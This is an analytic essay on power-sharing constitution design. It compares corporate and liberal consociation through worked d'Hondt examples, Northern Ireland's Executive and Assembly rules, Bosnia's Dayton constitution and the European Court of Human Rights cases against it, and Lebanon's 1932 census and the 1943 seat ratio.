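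They count a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. They find that a flexible amendment procedure and an adoption process that people regard as legitimate both help a constitution survive. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* likewise associates endurance with a relatively low threshold for amendment and with courts that can reinterpret the text.

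Elkins and colleagues' explanation centres on ambitious presidents and prime ministers. A leader who runs into a constitutional limit can amend the constitution or discard it, and is more likely to discard it if amendment is difficult. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

The US Constitution is an exception. It has lasted for more than two centuries with little of the flexibility, inclusiveness and detail that *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) associates with long life. The paper compares it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. One such case doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it is a poor model for drafters who want their constitution to last.

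These findings support adjustable constitutions more clearly than they support adjustable shares. A constitution can outlive the bargain it was meant to protect. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned to entrench military rule, survived the return to democracy with significant amendments, and Elkins and colleagues count this as endurance. If a constitution lasts because the majority can easily amend a minority's guaranteed share, its endurance does little to protect that minority. Elkins and colleagues also acknowledge that easy amendment may tempt leaders to test limits they would otherwise have respected.

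Many treaties expire or set a date for renegotiation. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they were more uncertain about how its benefits would turn out. Her finding doesn't show whether such limits make treaties last longer. A time limit also doesn't guarantee a new bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a weapon before 1967, had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without changing that rule.

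Both kinds of study face a selection problem, because founders choose their rules with the risks in mind. They can accept an easy amendment procedure if they trust one another, but then their constitution might have lasted just as long with a difficult one. Founders who fear one another will insist on fixed shares and vetoes, and their constitution may fail early whatever it says. Elkins and colleagues allow for other risks, such as wars and changes of regime, but distrust among founders is much harder to measure. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* also finds, in data on ethnic groups, that governments share power in anticipation of conflict. If power-sharing agreements break down more often than other constitutions, part of the reason may be that governments make them where war was already likely.

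## Deciding who holds the shares: named groups or whoever wins votes

Founders who guarantee shares of power must also decide who holds them. If the constitution gives posts to any party that wins enough votes, instead of to named groups, the shares can change at every election even though the procedure is fixed.

### Lijphart's theory and its two versions

The political scientist Arend Lijphart wanted to explain why Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had stayed stable despite deep social divisions. He called their system consociation, in which a divided society's organised communities share power. Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* (2019), lists the four elements Lijphart set out in 1977. The leaders of the main communities govern together in a grand coalition. Offices and public money go to communities in proportion to their size. Each community runs some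 of its own affairs, such as schools, and can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests.

These elements leave open how a community qualifies for a share. Lijphart later distinguished predetermination, in which the constitution names the groups, from self-determination, in which people form their own groups by voting for parties. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary renamed these corporate and liberal consociation in a 2007 article on Iraq's constitution. In their description, quoted in Juon and Bochsler's *The two faces of power-sharing* (2022), the liberal kind "rewards whatever salient political identities emerge in democratic elections".

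Corporate rules name the groups that share power, typically through reserved seats and group vetoes. Liberal constitutions use proportional elections, cabinet posts for every party above a low threshold, and supermajorities. The difference matters most when a group shrinks, because a named group keeps its veto at any size, while a two-thirds requirement protects only a minority with more than a third of the votes.

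Rules based on territory are harder to classify. If provincial borders follow the areas where ethnic groups live, seats for provinces work much like seats for groups, and Juon and Bochsler count them mainly as corporate. They count Nigeria as mainly liberal, because its presidential candidates need votes from many states and the state borders cut across the main groups.

### How the d'Hondt method moves posts

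The d'Hondt method is a liberal rule that hands out posts one at a time. At each step it divides each party's seats by one more than the number of posts the party already has, and the party with the highest result takes the next post.

| Party | Seats | ÷ 1 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 4 | Ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45 | 45 | 22.5 | 15 | 11.25 | 4 |
| Blue | 35 | 35 | 17.5 | 11.67 | 8.75 | 3 |
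| Green | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 1 |

The eight highest numbers are 45, 35, 22.5, 20, 17.5, 15, 11.67 and 11.25. Red has four of them, Blue three and Green one.

At the next election Red falls to 35 seats and Blue rises to 45. The same calculation now gives Red three ministries, Blue four and Green one. The change needs no constitutional amendment, so Red has no chance to block it. If the founders had instead reserved four ministries for Red's community, it would still have four.

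A small shift in seats can also change how the ministries are divided. If Red had lost two seats to Green, the parties would have had 43, 35 and 22 seats. Green's second number (11) would then have been higher than Red's fourth (10.75), and the parties would have received 3, 3 and 2 ministries.

Drafters still have to choose a formula, and any formula favours some parties over others. The Sainte-Laguë method divides by 1, 3, 5 and 7 instead, which helps small parties. With the seats in the table, it gives 3, 3 and 2.

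The d'Hondt method also rewards communities that vote together. If Green's voters split among three parties with 7, 7 and 6 seats, Red gets five ministries and Blue gets three. Green's voters get none, although they are still a fifth of the electorate and would have kept a ministry reserved for them.

### Northern Ireland's mixture

Northern Ireland uses d'Hondt to fill most posts in its Executive. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, share this cabinet under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. McCaffrey and Graham (2026), in *Public opinion on the Northern Ireland Assembly and Executive*, describe d'Hondt as dividing the seats automatically by electoral mandate. Parties also choose their ministries in d'Hondt order. The Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, earns ministries in the same way.

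The Assembly's voting rules are more corporate. Each of its 90 members registers as unionist, nationalist or "Other", and some decisions need cross-community support. Thirty members can require it for further decisions by signing a petition of concern, as the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* explains. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, a proposal has cross-community support if it wins either a majority of those voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists (called parallel consent), or 60% of those voting, including at least 40% of each group. The votes of "Other" members count only toward the overall total.

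Suppose there are 36 unionists, 36 nationalists and 18 Others, and everyone votes. A proposal supported by every nationalist, every Other and 14 unionists gets 68 votes but fails, because 14 is only 39% of the unionists. A proposal supported by every nationalist and 19 unionists, but no Others, gets 55 votes and passes.

The Executive's top two posts also depend on designation. Since 2007, the largest party has nominated the First Minister and the largest party in the other designation has nominated the deputy First Minister, according to The Irish Times' *Reforms that undermine Belfast Agreement will be ‘dangerous’, experts warn* (2025). The two ministers have equal powers, and if either party refuses to nominate, no Executive can form. Sinn Féin, the main nationalist party, walked out in 2017, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) in 2022. The Irish Times' *‘It’s a mess’: To collapse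 Stormont now would benefit no one* (2026) reports that Northern Ireland has had no devolved government for five of the last ten years.

Several parties now want to end this veto. Gould's *Stormont* (2026) reports that Alliance published such a plan in May 2026. Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Fein now say they want to liberate the Assembly* (2026) reproduces Sinn Féin's proposals. If the largest unionist or nationalist party declined to nominate, the right to do so would pass to other parties. Sinn Féin would keep the designations but look at giving "Other" votes more weight. The Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), a smaller nationalist party, also wants nominations to pass to the next eligible party. It would later consider voluntary coalitions and less reliance on designation, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026).

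The DUP is more sceptical. In a March 2026 debate, DUP Assembly member Jonathan Buckley argued that a party can walk away however the institutions are reformed (quoted in Slugger O'Toole's *SDLP Motion on ‘Equalising’ First Minister titles*, 2026). He is right, but under the proposed rules the remaining parties could go on governing. It is harder to say whether unionists would accept an Executive without their largest party. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* is critical of calls to weaken the consent principle, which requires substantial agreement from both communities' representatives.

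Voters are divided over how far reform should go. McCaffrey and Graham summarise a representative 2024 survey of 2,034 people, in which 53% wanted the right to nominate to pass to another party if the First Minister or deputy resigned. While 34% wanted it to stay within the same designation, only 20% wanted it to go to the next largest party regardless of designation. Many people who want to end one party's veto would therefore still keep the communal guarantee.

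British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 2 September that he first wanted a functioning Executive with a budget, and would continue the conversation about reform afterwards (McGrath, 2026, *Chambré Weekly Bulletin*). The next Assembly election is due in May 2027.

### Why parties at war want to be named

The political scientist Allison McCulloch compared the two models in *Consociational Settlements in Deeply Divided Societies* (2014). She found that corporate rules freeze one relationship between groups, make governments slower to form and in some cases harden divisions. But founders usually negotiate these settlements when group identities matter most and trust is lowest, so groups are unlikely to accept anything less than a guaranteed share. She notes research suggesting that warring parties are 38% more likely to agree to a peace deal if it includes power-sharing.

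The cases fit her argument. Nagle, drawing on McCulloch's work, lists Cyprus (1960), South Tyrol (1972), Burundi (1993) and Bosnia (1995) as corporate, and reports that McCulloch found only one contemporary consociation that matched the liberal model, Iraq (2005). Negotiators therefore seldom choose the liberal designs that scholars tend to prefer.

How much a liberal rule can reassure a group depends on what the group fears. A community with a stable fifth of the vote may fear that the majority will shut it out of government, and d'Hondt can prevent that as long as the community's voters vote together. But liberal rules can't reassure a community that expects to shrink, because those rules adapt by taking posts from parties that lose votes.

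Corporate rules create problems for people as well as governments. Somebody has to decide who belongs to each group, and people who belong to none, or would rather not say, have fewer political rights. Juon and Bochsler point out that an unlisted group can gain a share only by radically changing the constitution or overthrowing it. Under d'Hondt, such a group needs only to form a party and win enough seats.

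*The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* (2026) argues that the advantages of the liberal model have been overstated and the drawbacks of corporate rules exaggerated, and recommends returning to Lijphart's terms. Northern Ireland gives this some support, since d'Hondt names no community but most ministries still go to unionist and nationalist parties. *The limits of inclusion* adds that liberal democracies neglect minorities to a comparable degree, so removing the named groups doesn't by itself help people outside them. Even so, Alliance can win a ministry under Northern Ireland's rules, which it could not do if every ministry were reserved for a unionist or a nationalist.

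### Statistical evidence on democracy and peace

Juon and Bochsler tested the two models on 138 ethnically diverse countries between 1945 and 2016. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 for corporate and for liberal power-sharing, and compared each country with itself over time. A rise of 0.1 in the liberal score went with a rise of about 0.10 in an index of free and fair elections, also scored from 0 to 1, while the same rise in the corporate score went with a fall of about 0.03. On a second measure of democracy, the liberal effect was about as strong, but they could not distinguish the corporate effect from zero.

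The gap between the two models held up in all the main checks, but the harm from corporate rules did not. That harm disappeared when the outcome was the change in democracy rather than its level, and in one test that matched similar countries, the corporate effect turned positive. The safer conclusion is that liberal rules are associated with better elections, while the effect of corporate rules is uncertain.

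These results face the same selection problem as the research on how long constitutions last. Juon and Bochsler tried to correct for it with outside influences, such as the constitutions of neighbouring countries and of states that sent mediators, but these influences predicted the choice of rules only weakly. They also expected power-sharing to help democracy most after civil wars, but the liberal effect seemed slightly weaker in those years, though still clearly positive.

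The evidence on peace is less useful to a drafter making this choice. Juon and Bochsler cite several studies that find power-sharing helps to prevent violent conflict, but they note that most systematic work does not separate corporate from liberal rules. Those studies can support sharing power, but they don't show whether the constitution should name the groups. The findings on democracy don't settle this either, because a rule that makes elections less free might still be the only one that armed groups will accept.

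### Designs between the two models

In South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of northern Italy, the 1972 autonomy statute names three language groups: German, Italian and Ladin. Each group gets public posts in proportion to its share of the population, which comes from declarations that residents make at a census every ten years. If the groups' shares were 70%, 25% and 5%, they would get 140, 50 and 10 of 200 posts. If the next census gave 65%, 30% and 5%, they would get 130, 60 and 10.

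South Tyrol's rule is corporate, but a formula adjusts each group's share automatically. A growing group gains posts without needing a change to the statute, though a new group still gets none of its own. Because jobs depend on the language residents declare, they have a reason to declare whichever language improves their prospects, which may make the count of speakers less accurate.

Another approach guarantees a seat to a minority but lets everyone help choose who fills it. The Swiss canton of Bern reserves a government seat for a French-speaking politician from the Bernese Jura. Bogaards describes how, since 1994, the seat has gone to the candidate with the highest geometric mean of two vote shares, one in the Bernese Jura and one in the whole canton. Suppose one candidate has 55% in the Jura and 5% in the canton, another has 5% and 60%, and a third has 40% and 35%. Their scores are 17%,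 17% and 37%, so the third candidate wins without coming first in either count. The majority can't impose its favourite on the minority, and a candidate whom only the minority likes will struggle to win.

### Whether corporate rules can be phased out

Lijphart hoped that power-sharing might eventually make itself unnecessary, and some of his original cases support this. *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy* (Stojanović, 2019) reports that the share of Austrians who thought they formed a distinct nation rose from 47% in 1966 to 80% in 1993, while consociation declined. In Switzerland, Catholics had an informal claim to about two of the seven government seats after the civil war of 1847, and the division between Catholics and Protestants has since almost vanished from politics.

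These are weak precedents for abolishing a corporate rule. Swiss Catholics had no reserved seats, so their informal share could fade without anyone having to vote for an amendment. Lijphart explains the different outcomes by arguing that ethnic and linguistic divisions need power-sharing for longer than religious and ideological ones. Belgium, which is divided by language, has become more corporate. Its score in Juon and Bochsler's data rose from 0.85 for 1970–1992 to 0.98 for the period starting in 1993.

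The countries in the same data that moved from corporate towards liberal rules are not encouraging models. In 2009, Sudan's corporate score fell from 0.68 to 0.13 or less and its liberal score rose from zero to about 0.5. The south voted to secede in 2011. Ethiopia made a smaller shift in the same direction in 1994, under a government that used ethnic inclusion partly to legitimise a one-party system.

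Switching from a corporate rule to a liberal one is easiest when both would give the same result. If the constitution reserves four, three and one of the eight ministries for three communities, and their parties hold 45, 35 and 20 seats, switching to d'Hondt would not immediately take a ministry from any community. A community that expects to lose votes will still object, and can block the change if it has a veto.

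Founders could instead write an end date into the original settlement, before anyone knows who will gain from it. But a group that signed because it feared becoming weaker would lose its protection at about the time it expected to need it. Nagle's interviews with Lebanese politicians and activists suggest that people who want change may also disagree about what should replace the old rule. Their different ideas of ethnicity led them to support different reforms, and the disagreement helped to block all of them.

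## When named groups exclude everyone else: Bosnia and Herzegovina

The Dayton Peace Agreement ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995, and its Annex 4 is still the country's constitution. The parties agreed the text in English, and neither voters nor a parliament approved it. The constitution creates a corporate consociation, in which Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs are "constituent peoples" and everyone else is classed as "Others". The Others include Roma, Jews, many children of mixed marriages and people who decline to state an ethnicity. They cannot join the state Presidency or the second chamber of parliament.

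### The Dayton rules

The country consists mainly of two self-governing parts, called Entities. Most Bosniaks and Croats live in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and most Serbs live in Republika Srpska. The constitution divides the highest offices by both ethnic group and Entity. Its main provisions appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009).

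Voters in the Federation elect the Bosniak and Croat members of the three-person Presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb member. Each person has one vote, so a voter in the Federation can vote for a Bosniak or a Croat candidate, but not both.

Both chambers of parliament must approve every law. Citizens of any ethnicity can stand for the House of Representatives, which has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniaks and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska, and politicians in the Entities' parliaments choose them.

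In the House of Peoples, three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy a "vital interest" of that people. The proposal then needs a majority of each people's delegates (Bosniak, Croat and Serb), so the same three can defeat it. If another people's delegates object to the declaration and a joint commission can't settle the dispute, the Constitutional Court reviews only whether the procedure was correct. Each Entity also has a veto, because a proposal fails if two thirds of the Entity's members in either chamber vote against it. In the House of Representatives, ten members from Republika Srpska, or 24% of the chamber, are enough to block a proposal.

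These rules also exclude many members of the constituent peoples. A Serb living in the Federation can't stand for the Presidency, and neither can a Bosniak or Croat living in Republika Srpska. The 2013 census figures imply that this affects about 56,000 Serbs and 200,000 Bosniaks and Croats, together roughly twice the number of Others. The excluded Serbs, Bosniaks, Croats and Others make up about 11% of the population, counting children.

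### Equal shares and two censuses

Each constituent people has a third of the seats in the Presidency and the House of Peoples. The table compares that share with the 1991 census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) and the 2013 figures in Stojanović (2018), *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes*.

| Group | Share of seats | Population, 1991 | Ratio, 1991 | Population, 2013 | Ratio, 2013 |
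|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 33.3% | 43.5% | 0.77 | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Croats | 33.3% | 17.4% | 1.92 | 15.4% | 2.16 |
| Serbs | 33.3% | 31.2% | 1.07 | 30.8% | 1.08 |
| Others | 0% | 7.9% | 0 | 3.7% | 0 |

The deviation index was 18% on the 1991 figures and 20% on the 2013 figures, so most of the mismatch existed from the start. The negotiators wanted equality between the parties whose consent could end the war and did not try to match population.

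The ethnic makeup of the two Entities changed far more than that of the country as a whole. Serbs fell from 17.6% of the population in the Federation's territory in 1991 to 2.5% in 2013. In Republika Srpska, Bosniaks fell from 28% to 14% and Croats from 9.2% to 2.4%.

### Why some posts follow the 1991 census

In 2002 the High Representative, the international official who oversees the civilian side of the Dayton agreement, amended the Federation's constitution. The amendments require all calculations that need population data to use the 1991 census until "Annex 7 is fully implemented". Annex 7 gives refugees and displaced people the right to return home. Until it is fully implemented, the Federation's government has eight Bosniak, five Croat and three Serb ministers. The *Decision Amending the Constitution of the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, published by the High Representative's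 office (OHR), also applies the 1991 census to posts in the ministries of the Federation's cantons.

A strong argument for this freeze is that, if posts had followed a post-war count, communities that expelled their neighbours would have gained those neighbours' posts as well as their homes. According to a separate opinion in Sejdić and Finci, the war left at least 100,000 people dead or missing and drove almost 1.3 million out of the country. Much of this displacement was deliberate expulsion. The Serbs' three posts out of 16 ministers make up 19%, close to their share of the population in the Federation's territory in 1991. In proportion to the 2013 census, they would get 0.4 of a minister.

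Allocating posts by a new count could also have made the expulsions harder to reverse. Families are less likely to return to a town where nobody from their community holds office, and each family that stays away lowers the community's share in the next count. Armies also have one more reason to drive people out if they expect posts to be allocated by the latest population figures. One advantage of the 1991 census was that no wartime commander could alter it.

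Using the 1991 population shares disadvantages the people who live in the Federation now. In a canton with 1,000 public posts, whose population has changed in the same way as the Federation's, the 1991 shares would give Serbs 176 posts, while the 2013 shares would give them 25. The extra 151 posts are closed to other residents, who may have had no part in the expulsions. Some of them are Bosniaks whom Serb forces drove out of what is now Republika Srpska.

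Reserved posts have also done little to bring people back, judging by the Serbs' 2.5% share in 2013. They protect returnees' claim to representation, but families also need housing, work and safety to return.

The 2002 amendments included a replacement, a looser set of minimum shares to apply once Annex 7 had been carried out, but set no date for the change. Twenty years later, OHR's *Decision Enacting Amendments to the Constitution of the Federation* (2022) noted that nobody had yet declared Annex 7 implemented. Drafters who freeze a baseline to avoid rewarding violence would do better to end the freeze on a fixed date, or at a measurable level of return, than to wait for a declaration that no one may want to make.

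### Sejdić and Finci

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had held prominent public positions. In 2006 they complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they could not stand for the Presidency or the House of Peoples because they did not declare themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb.

The mediators at Dayton knew that the ethnic rules probably conflicted with human rights, according to an account cited in the judgment by Nystuen, a legal adviser at the talks. They reluctantly accepted the rules because some of the warring parties insisted on them, but added a clause that might allow later generations to phase the rules out. The clause gives the European Convention on Human Rights "priority over all other law".

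The clause did not work as they had hoped. In two decisions in 2006, the country's Constitutional Court held that the Convention did not have priority over the constitution. In a third, on a complaint from Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak from Republika Srpska who wanted to stand for the Presidency, it ruled that conditions in the country still justified his exclusion.

The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges reached a different conclusion in December 2009. It accepted that the rules had pursued a legitimate aim in 1995, when the ceasefire was fragile and peace required the approval of all three peoples. These conditions could explain, "without necessarily justifying", the absence of other communities from the peace talks. But the Court could judge only the period after Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention in 2002, and it thought the situation had improved. The former enemies had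 given up control of their separate armies in 2005, the country had signed an association agreement with the European Union (EU) in 2008, and parliament had amended the constitution for the first time in 2009.

The Court also asked whether a less severe rule could keep the peace. It did not demand simple majority rule, agreeing that the country might not yet be ready for it. It relied on opinions of the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of constitutional experts, to show that the three peoples could share power without excluding everyone else. It therefore found the exclusion disproportionate. When the state joined the Council of Europe in 2002, it had also promised to review its election law.

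The judges ruled by 14 votes to three that the rules for the House of Peoples were unlawfully discriminatory, and by 16 to one that those for the Presidency were. Judge Ljiljana Mijović, joined by Judge Khanlar Hajiyev, dissented only on the House of Peoples. She argued that nobody has a right to stand for it, because the Entities' parliaments appoint its members. She also questioned how much the situation had improved, because more than 1.2 million people had not returned to their pre-war homes.

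Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented from the rulings on both bodies, writing, "I cannot endorse a Court that sows ideals and harvests massacre." The Court had accepted limits on electoral rights for much less serious reasons, such as length of residence. He also thought a distant court could not tell when the danger of war had passed.

Nobody can test Bonello's warning until the judgment is carried out. The warning seems more convincing for the Presidency, where an Other could take a seat only if one of the three peoples lost it. In the House of Peoples, parliament could add seats for Others and leave each people's veto as it is.

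Stojanović sets out a case that the harm is limited. Others can stand for the House of Representatives and join the cabinet, and a man of Jewish background was foreign minister from 2006 to 2010. Since nobody checks declarations of ethnicity, Others could also declare themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb just for an election. But they would have to misstate who they are, and the House of Peoples can block every law the House of Representatives passes.

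### From Zornić to Kovačević

Azra Zornić refused to declare an ethnicity and described herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In 2014 the Court ruled that she should be able to stand for election whatever her reasons for not declaring one. Her position is common among the Others. According to Stojanović, 37,110 people gave their identity as "Bosnian" in the 2013 census and 27,055 made no declaration, compared with 12,583 Roma and 274 Jews.

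Pilav won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2016. A seat for Others would not have helped him, because he belonged to a constituent people but lived in the wrong Entity to stand for its seat. A full remedy therefore also has to loosen the link between ethnicity and territory. The court again found the rules on who can stand for election discriminatory in Šlaku in 2016 and Pudarić in 2020.

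Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser from Sarajevo, complained as a voter rather than as a candidate that the rules on ethnicity and residence kept him from voting for the people he preferred. In August 2023 a seven-judge Chamber agreed by six votes to one. If that ruling had stood, voters as well as excluded candidates could have held the state responsible for these rules.

The government asked for a rehearing, and on 25 June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible. It held that Kovačević had abused the right to apply by making unfounded accusations against the Court's then president and others. It also found that he had given deceptive information about his ethnicity. Sarajevo City Council's website had listed him as a Croat until he asked during the case for the entry to be removed. Separately, the judges held that he was not a victim, because he had not shown that the rules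 harmed him directly as a voter. They considered his complaint an attack on the constitutional system in general.

An article in Verfassungsblog (2025) questioned whether the second chamber was still under strict judicial scrutiny. The justice minister of Republika Srpska welcomed the Grand Chamber's decision, according to SRNA's *Bukejlović*. FENA's *Troika* (2025) reports that the governing Troika coalition answered the Court's critics by saying earlier rulings had clearly confirmed discrimination. The Troika is right about those rulings, because the Grand Chamber distinguished Kovačević's case from Sejdić and Finci without overruling the earlier judgment.

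### Why the judgments remain unexecuted

The judgments require a change to the state constitution, which the Court has no power to make. The Committee of Ministers, where Council of Europe governments supervise the execution of judgments, can only press the country to act, and has done so repeatedly since 2011. The High Representative can't amend the state constitution either, but he amended the Federation's on election day in October 2022, enlarging its House of Peoples from 58 delegates to 80. Avaz's *The High Representative imposes amendments to the BiH Election Law* reports that the larger chamber would correct the worst over-representation in cantons where a people has very few members.

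Only parliament can change the state rules, and the House of Peoples must agree. After the 2022 elections, the Croatian Democratic Union (HDZ BiH) held three of the five Croat seats there, and the Alliance of Independent Social Democrats (SNSD) held three of the five Serb seats, so either party can use the vital-interest veto alone. The delegates would also be voting on a rule that keeps competitors out of their seats.

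Even if politicians agreed in principle to change the rules, they would still have to choose a replacement. If the Federation's two seats in the Presidency were open to everyone, two Bosniaks could win them, since Bosniaks made up 70% of the Federation's population in 2013 and Croats 22%. In 2006 the Venice Commission examined a proposal of this kind and noted that it would need a limit of one member from each people. With that limit, a candidate could lose to someone with fewer votes, and an Other could still win the seat that now belongs to a Croat.

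The Commission preferred that parliament elect the Presidency. But in the version it reviewed, each people's delegates in the House of Peoples would select the candidates, and the Commission thought an Other would be extremely unlikely to win.

Croat parties have a further reason to distrust reform. At equal turnout, about a third of the Federation's Bosniaks can already outvote all its Croats by voting in the Croat contest. The parties may therefore want any reform to give them more control of the Croat seat, while the Strasbourg judgments require the country to open it to others.

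If the 15 seats in the House of Peoples matched population shares, Croats as a group would lose the most, dropping from five seats to about two, while Bosniaks would rise from five to seven or eight. Serbs would keep four or five, so the number of seats matters less to Serb parties than the veto and the territorial rules. In a report to the UN Security Council, the government of Republika Srpska (2018) claimed a mandate to "honor and protect" the Dayton structure. But Croats in Republika Srpska and Serbs in the Federation can't hold the seats reserved for their own peoples, so the parties that control those seats benefit most.

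Those parties have suffered little from the delay. The 2008 agreement with the EU committed the country to change its election law within one or two years, and a coalition agreement of November 2022 promised the reforms again. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers deplored the lack of any amendment and warned that time was running out before the 2026 elections. The Grand Chamber noted in June 2025 that the earlier judgments had still not been executed, and its decision on Kovačević left both the exclusion and the duty to end it in place. The country has held four general elections under these rules since Sejdić and Finci, and without an amendment the one due in October 2026 would be the fifth.

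## Setting shares from a disputed count: Lebanon, 1943 to 1975

Unlike the equal shares that Bosnia's three peoples received whatever their numbers, Lebanon's ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones was supposed to reflect a count. The 1932 census supported anything from near equality to more than seven to five, depending on which emigrants one counted, though many accounts treat the seat ratio as a copy of it. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) gives the census total as 793,246, "with a Christian majority in the ratio of 6 to 5". Country Studies, a website that carries the Library of Congress's handbooks, gives the same ratio but says that it included emigrants.

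### One census, several ratios

France created Lebanon in its present borders in 1920, when it governed the area under a mandate from the League of Nations. It joined mostly Muslim districts to Mount Lebanon, a former Ottoman province where at least two thirds of the people were Christian. In the enlarged country, Christians and Muslims were about equal in number. Mount Lebanon had lost about a quarter of its people to emigration, largely because its silk industry was failing. Most of those who left were Christians.

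The 1932 census recorded 793,396 residents and 254,987 emigrants, and 85% of the emigrants were Christian. The ratios below are calculated from the official tables, which Jaulin reproduces. "Muslims" includes the Druze, as it did when politicians divided the seats.

| Who counts as Lebanese | Christians | Muslims | Christians for every five Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% | 5.1 |
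| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 5.7 |
| The same groups, in the government's own figures | 53.3% | 45.5% | 5.9 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% | 7.2 |

Lebanese nationality began on 30 August 1924. People living in Lebanon that day became Lebanese automatically, and those who had already emigrated had two years to apply. After the census, President Charles Debbas decided that these emigrants must also return permanently, which removed most of them from the count. The government used the resulting figures to share out public posts.

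The usual account is therefore partly right, since one version of the census gives a ratio close to six to five. But politicians had already decided whom to leave out of that version, and they argued about those exclusions again in 1943.

### The bargaining of 1943

In 1943 the French put Ayoub Tabet, a Protestant, in charge of the state to organise elections. The previous chamber had 22 Christians and 20 Muslims. Tabet decreed a chamber of 32 Christians and 22 Muslims, because he counted every emigrant who had applied for nationality, either in the 1920s or when France and Turkey reopened applications in 1937. His published table listed 159,573 of these emigrants, 88% of them Christian. Including them raised the Christian share of the count from 54.1% to 58.4%.

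Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the elections. Most Christian leaders, including the Maronite patriarch, refused to make concessions. The French replaced Tabet, and Egypt's prime minister, Mustafa Nahhas, agreed with the French general Georges Catroux on 29 Christian seats and 24 Muslim ones. That split matches the "residents" in Tabet's table, so the negotiators had dropped the emigrants who applied from abroad. But Jaulin points out that Tabet's "residents" included people who had emigrated since August 1924.

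The British envoy, Edward Spears, then suggested 30 seats for Christians and 25 for Muslims until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. This gave each side one more seat than the previous proposal and barely changed the Christian share, which went from 54.7% to 54.5%. But the new ratio, six to five, was simple enough to serve as a focal point and easy to apply to a chamber of another size. Christians would have a smaller share than under Tabet's decree, but still more than the 52.4% they had held in the previous chamber.

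Both communities could claim to be under-represented. If only the residents of 1932 counted, the representation ratio was 0.93 for Muslims and 1.09 for Christians. If all emigrants counted too, it was 0.93 for Christians and 1.13 for Muslims. The ratio of Christian to Muslim seats lay almost halfway between the two sides' preferred counts. Jaulin concludes that politicians can shape population figures to fit a political agreement, whereas most people assume that the agreement is based on the figures.

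### Maktabi and Jaulin on the majority

Some scholars doubt that Christians were ever the majority. In *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited*, Maktabi (1999) argued that Muslims had outnumbered Christians since the modern state began. *The World’s Most Dangerous Census*, published in The Nation, quotes her conclusion that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance".

The official figures that Jaulin reproduces show 10,477 more Christians than Muslims among the residents. He also says Maktabi was wrong to think that the census rules let emigrants become Lebanese without applying for nationality. In his account, the rules did not change the nationality law in this way. The historian Kais Firro claimed that Christians would have been a minority without the emigrants, but Jaulin thinks Firro confused emigrants with 7,667 residents who were temporarily away.

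Jaulin is right about the published figures, but a lead of ten thousand is small for such a disorderly census. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunni, and others asked officials to record them as Syrian. The Maronite patriarch complained that the census had counted Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, while Muslim leaders objected to the inclusion of Armenian refugees. Without the 31,992 Armenian Christians it included, the resident population would have been 50.8% Muslim. Nobody can now establish how many of these people belonged in the count.

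If Maktabi is right, the seats were mismatched with the resident population from the start. By Jaulin's figures, the original mismatch was only about 4.5 percentage points, so any large gap in later decades came mostly from subsequent population change.

### What the National Pact covered besides seats

The seat ratio was part of a wider bargain, the unwritten National Pact, which Bechara al-Khoury, a Maronite, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni, reached in the summer of 1943. By the autumn Khoury was president and Solh was prime minister. *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (el-Khazen, 1991) describes the pact as the only settlement that both men's communities could accept at the time.

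The National Pact mainly concerned Lebanon's foreign alignment. Many Christians had relied on French protection, and many Sunni leaders had wanted to join Syria. Each side gave up its preference in exchange for an independent Lebanon with what Solh called an "Arab face". In 1949 the journalist Georges Naccache objected that two negations do not make a nation.

The Pact is also the usual source for the rule that the president must be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. The Nation dates the reservation of all three offices to 1943. But el-Khazen reports that the Greek Orthodox and Greek Catholics were still competing with the Shia for the speakership in the mid-1940s, and that a Greek Orthodox candidate defeated a Shia for the post in 1946. At least the speakership, therefore, was not firmly reserved until later.

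Anyone could check whether parliament had the bargain's six Christians for every five Muslims, but its term "Arab face" had no agreed meaning. El-Khazen argues that the founders mistakenly assumed that agreement among leaders reflected support among their communities, and that neighboring governments would remain moderate and friendly to the West.
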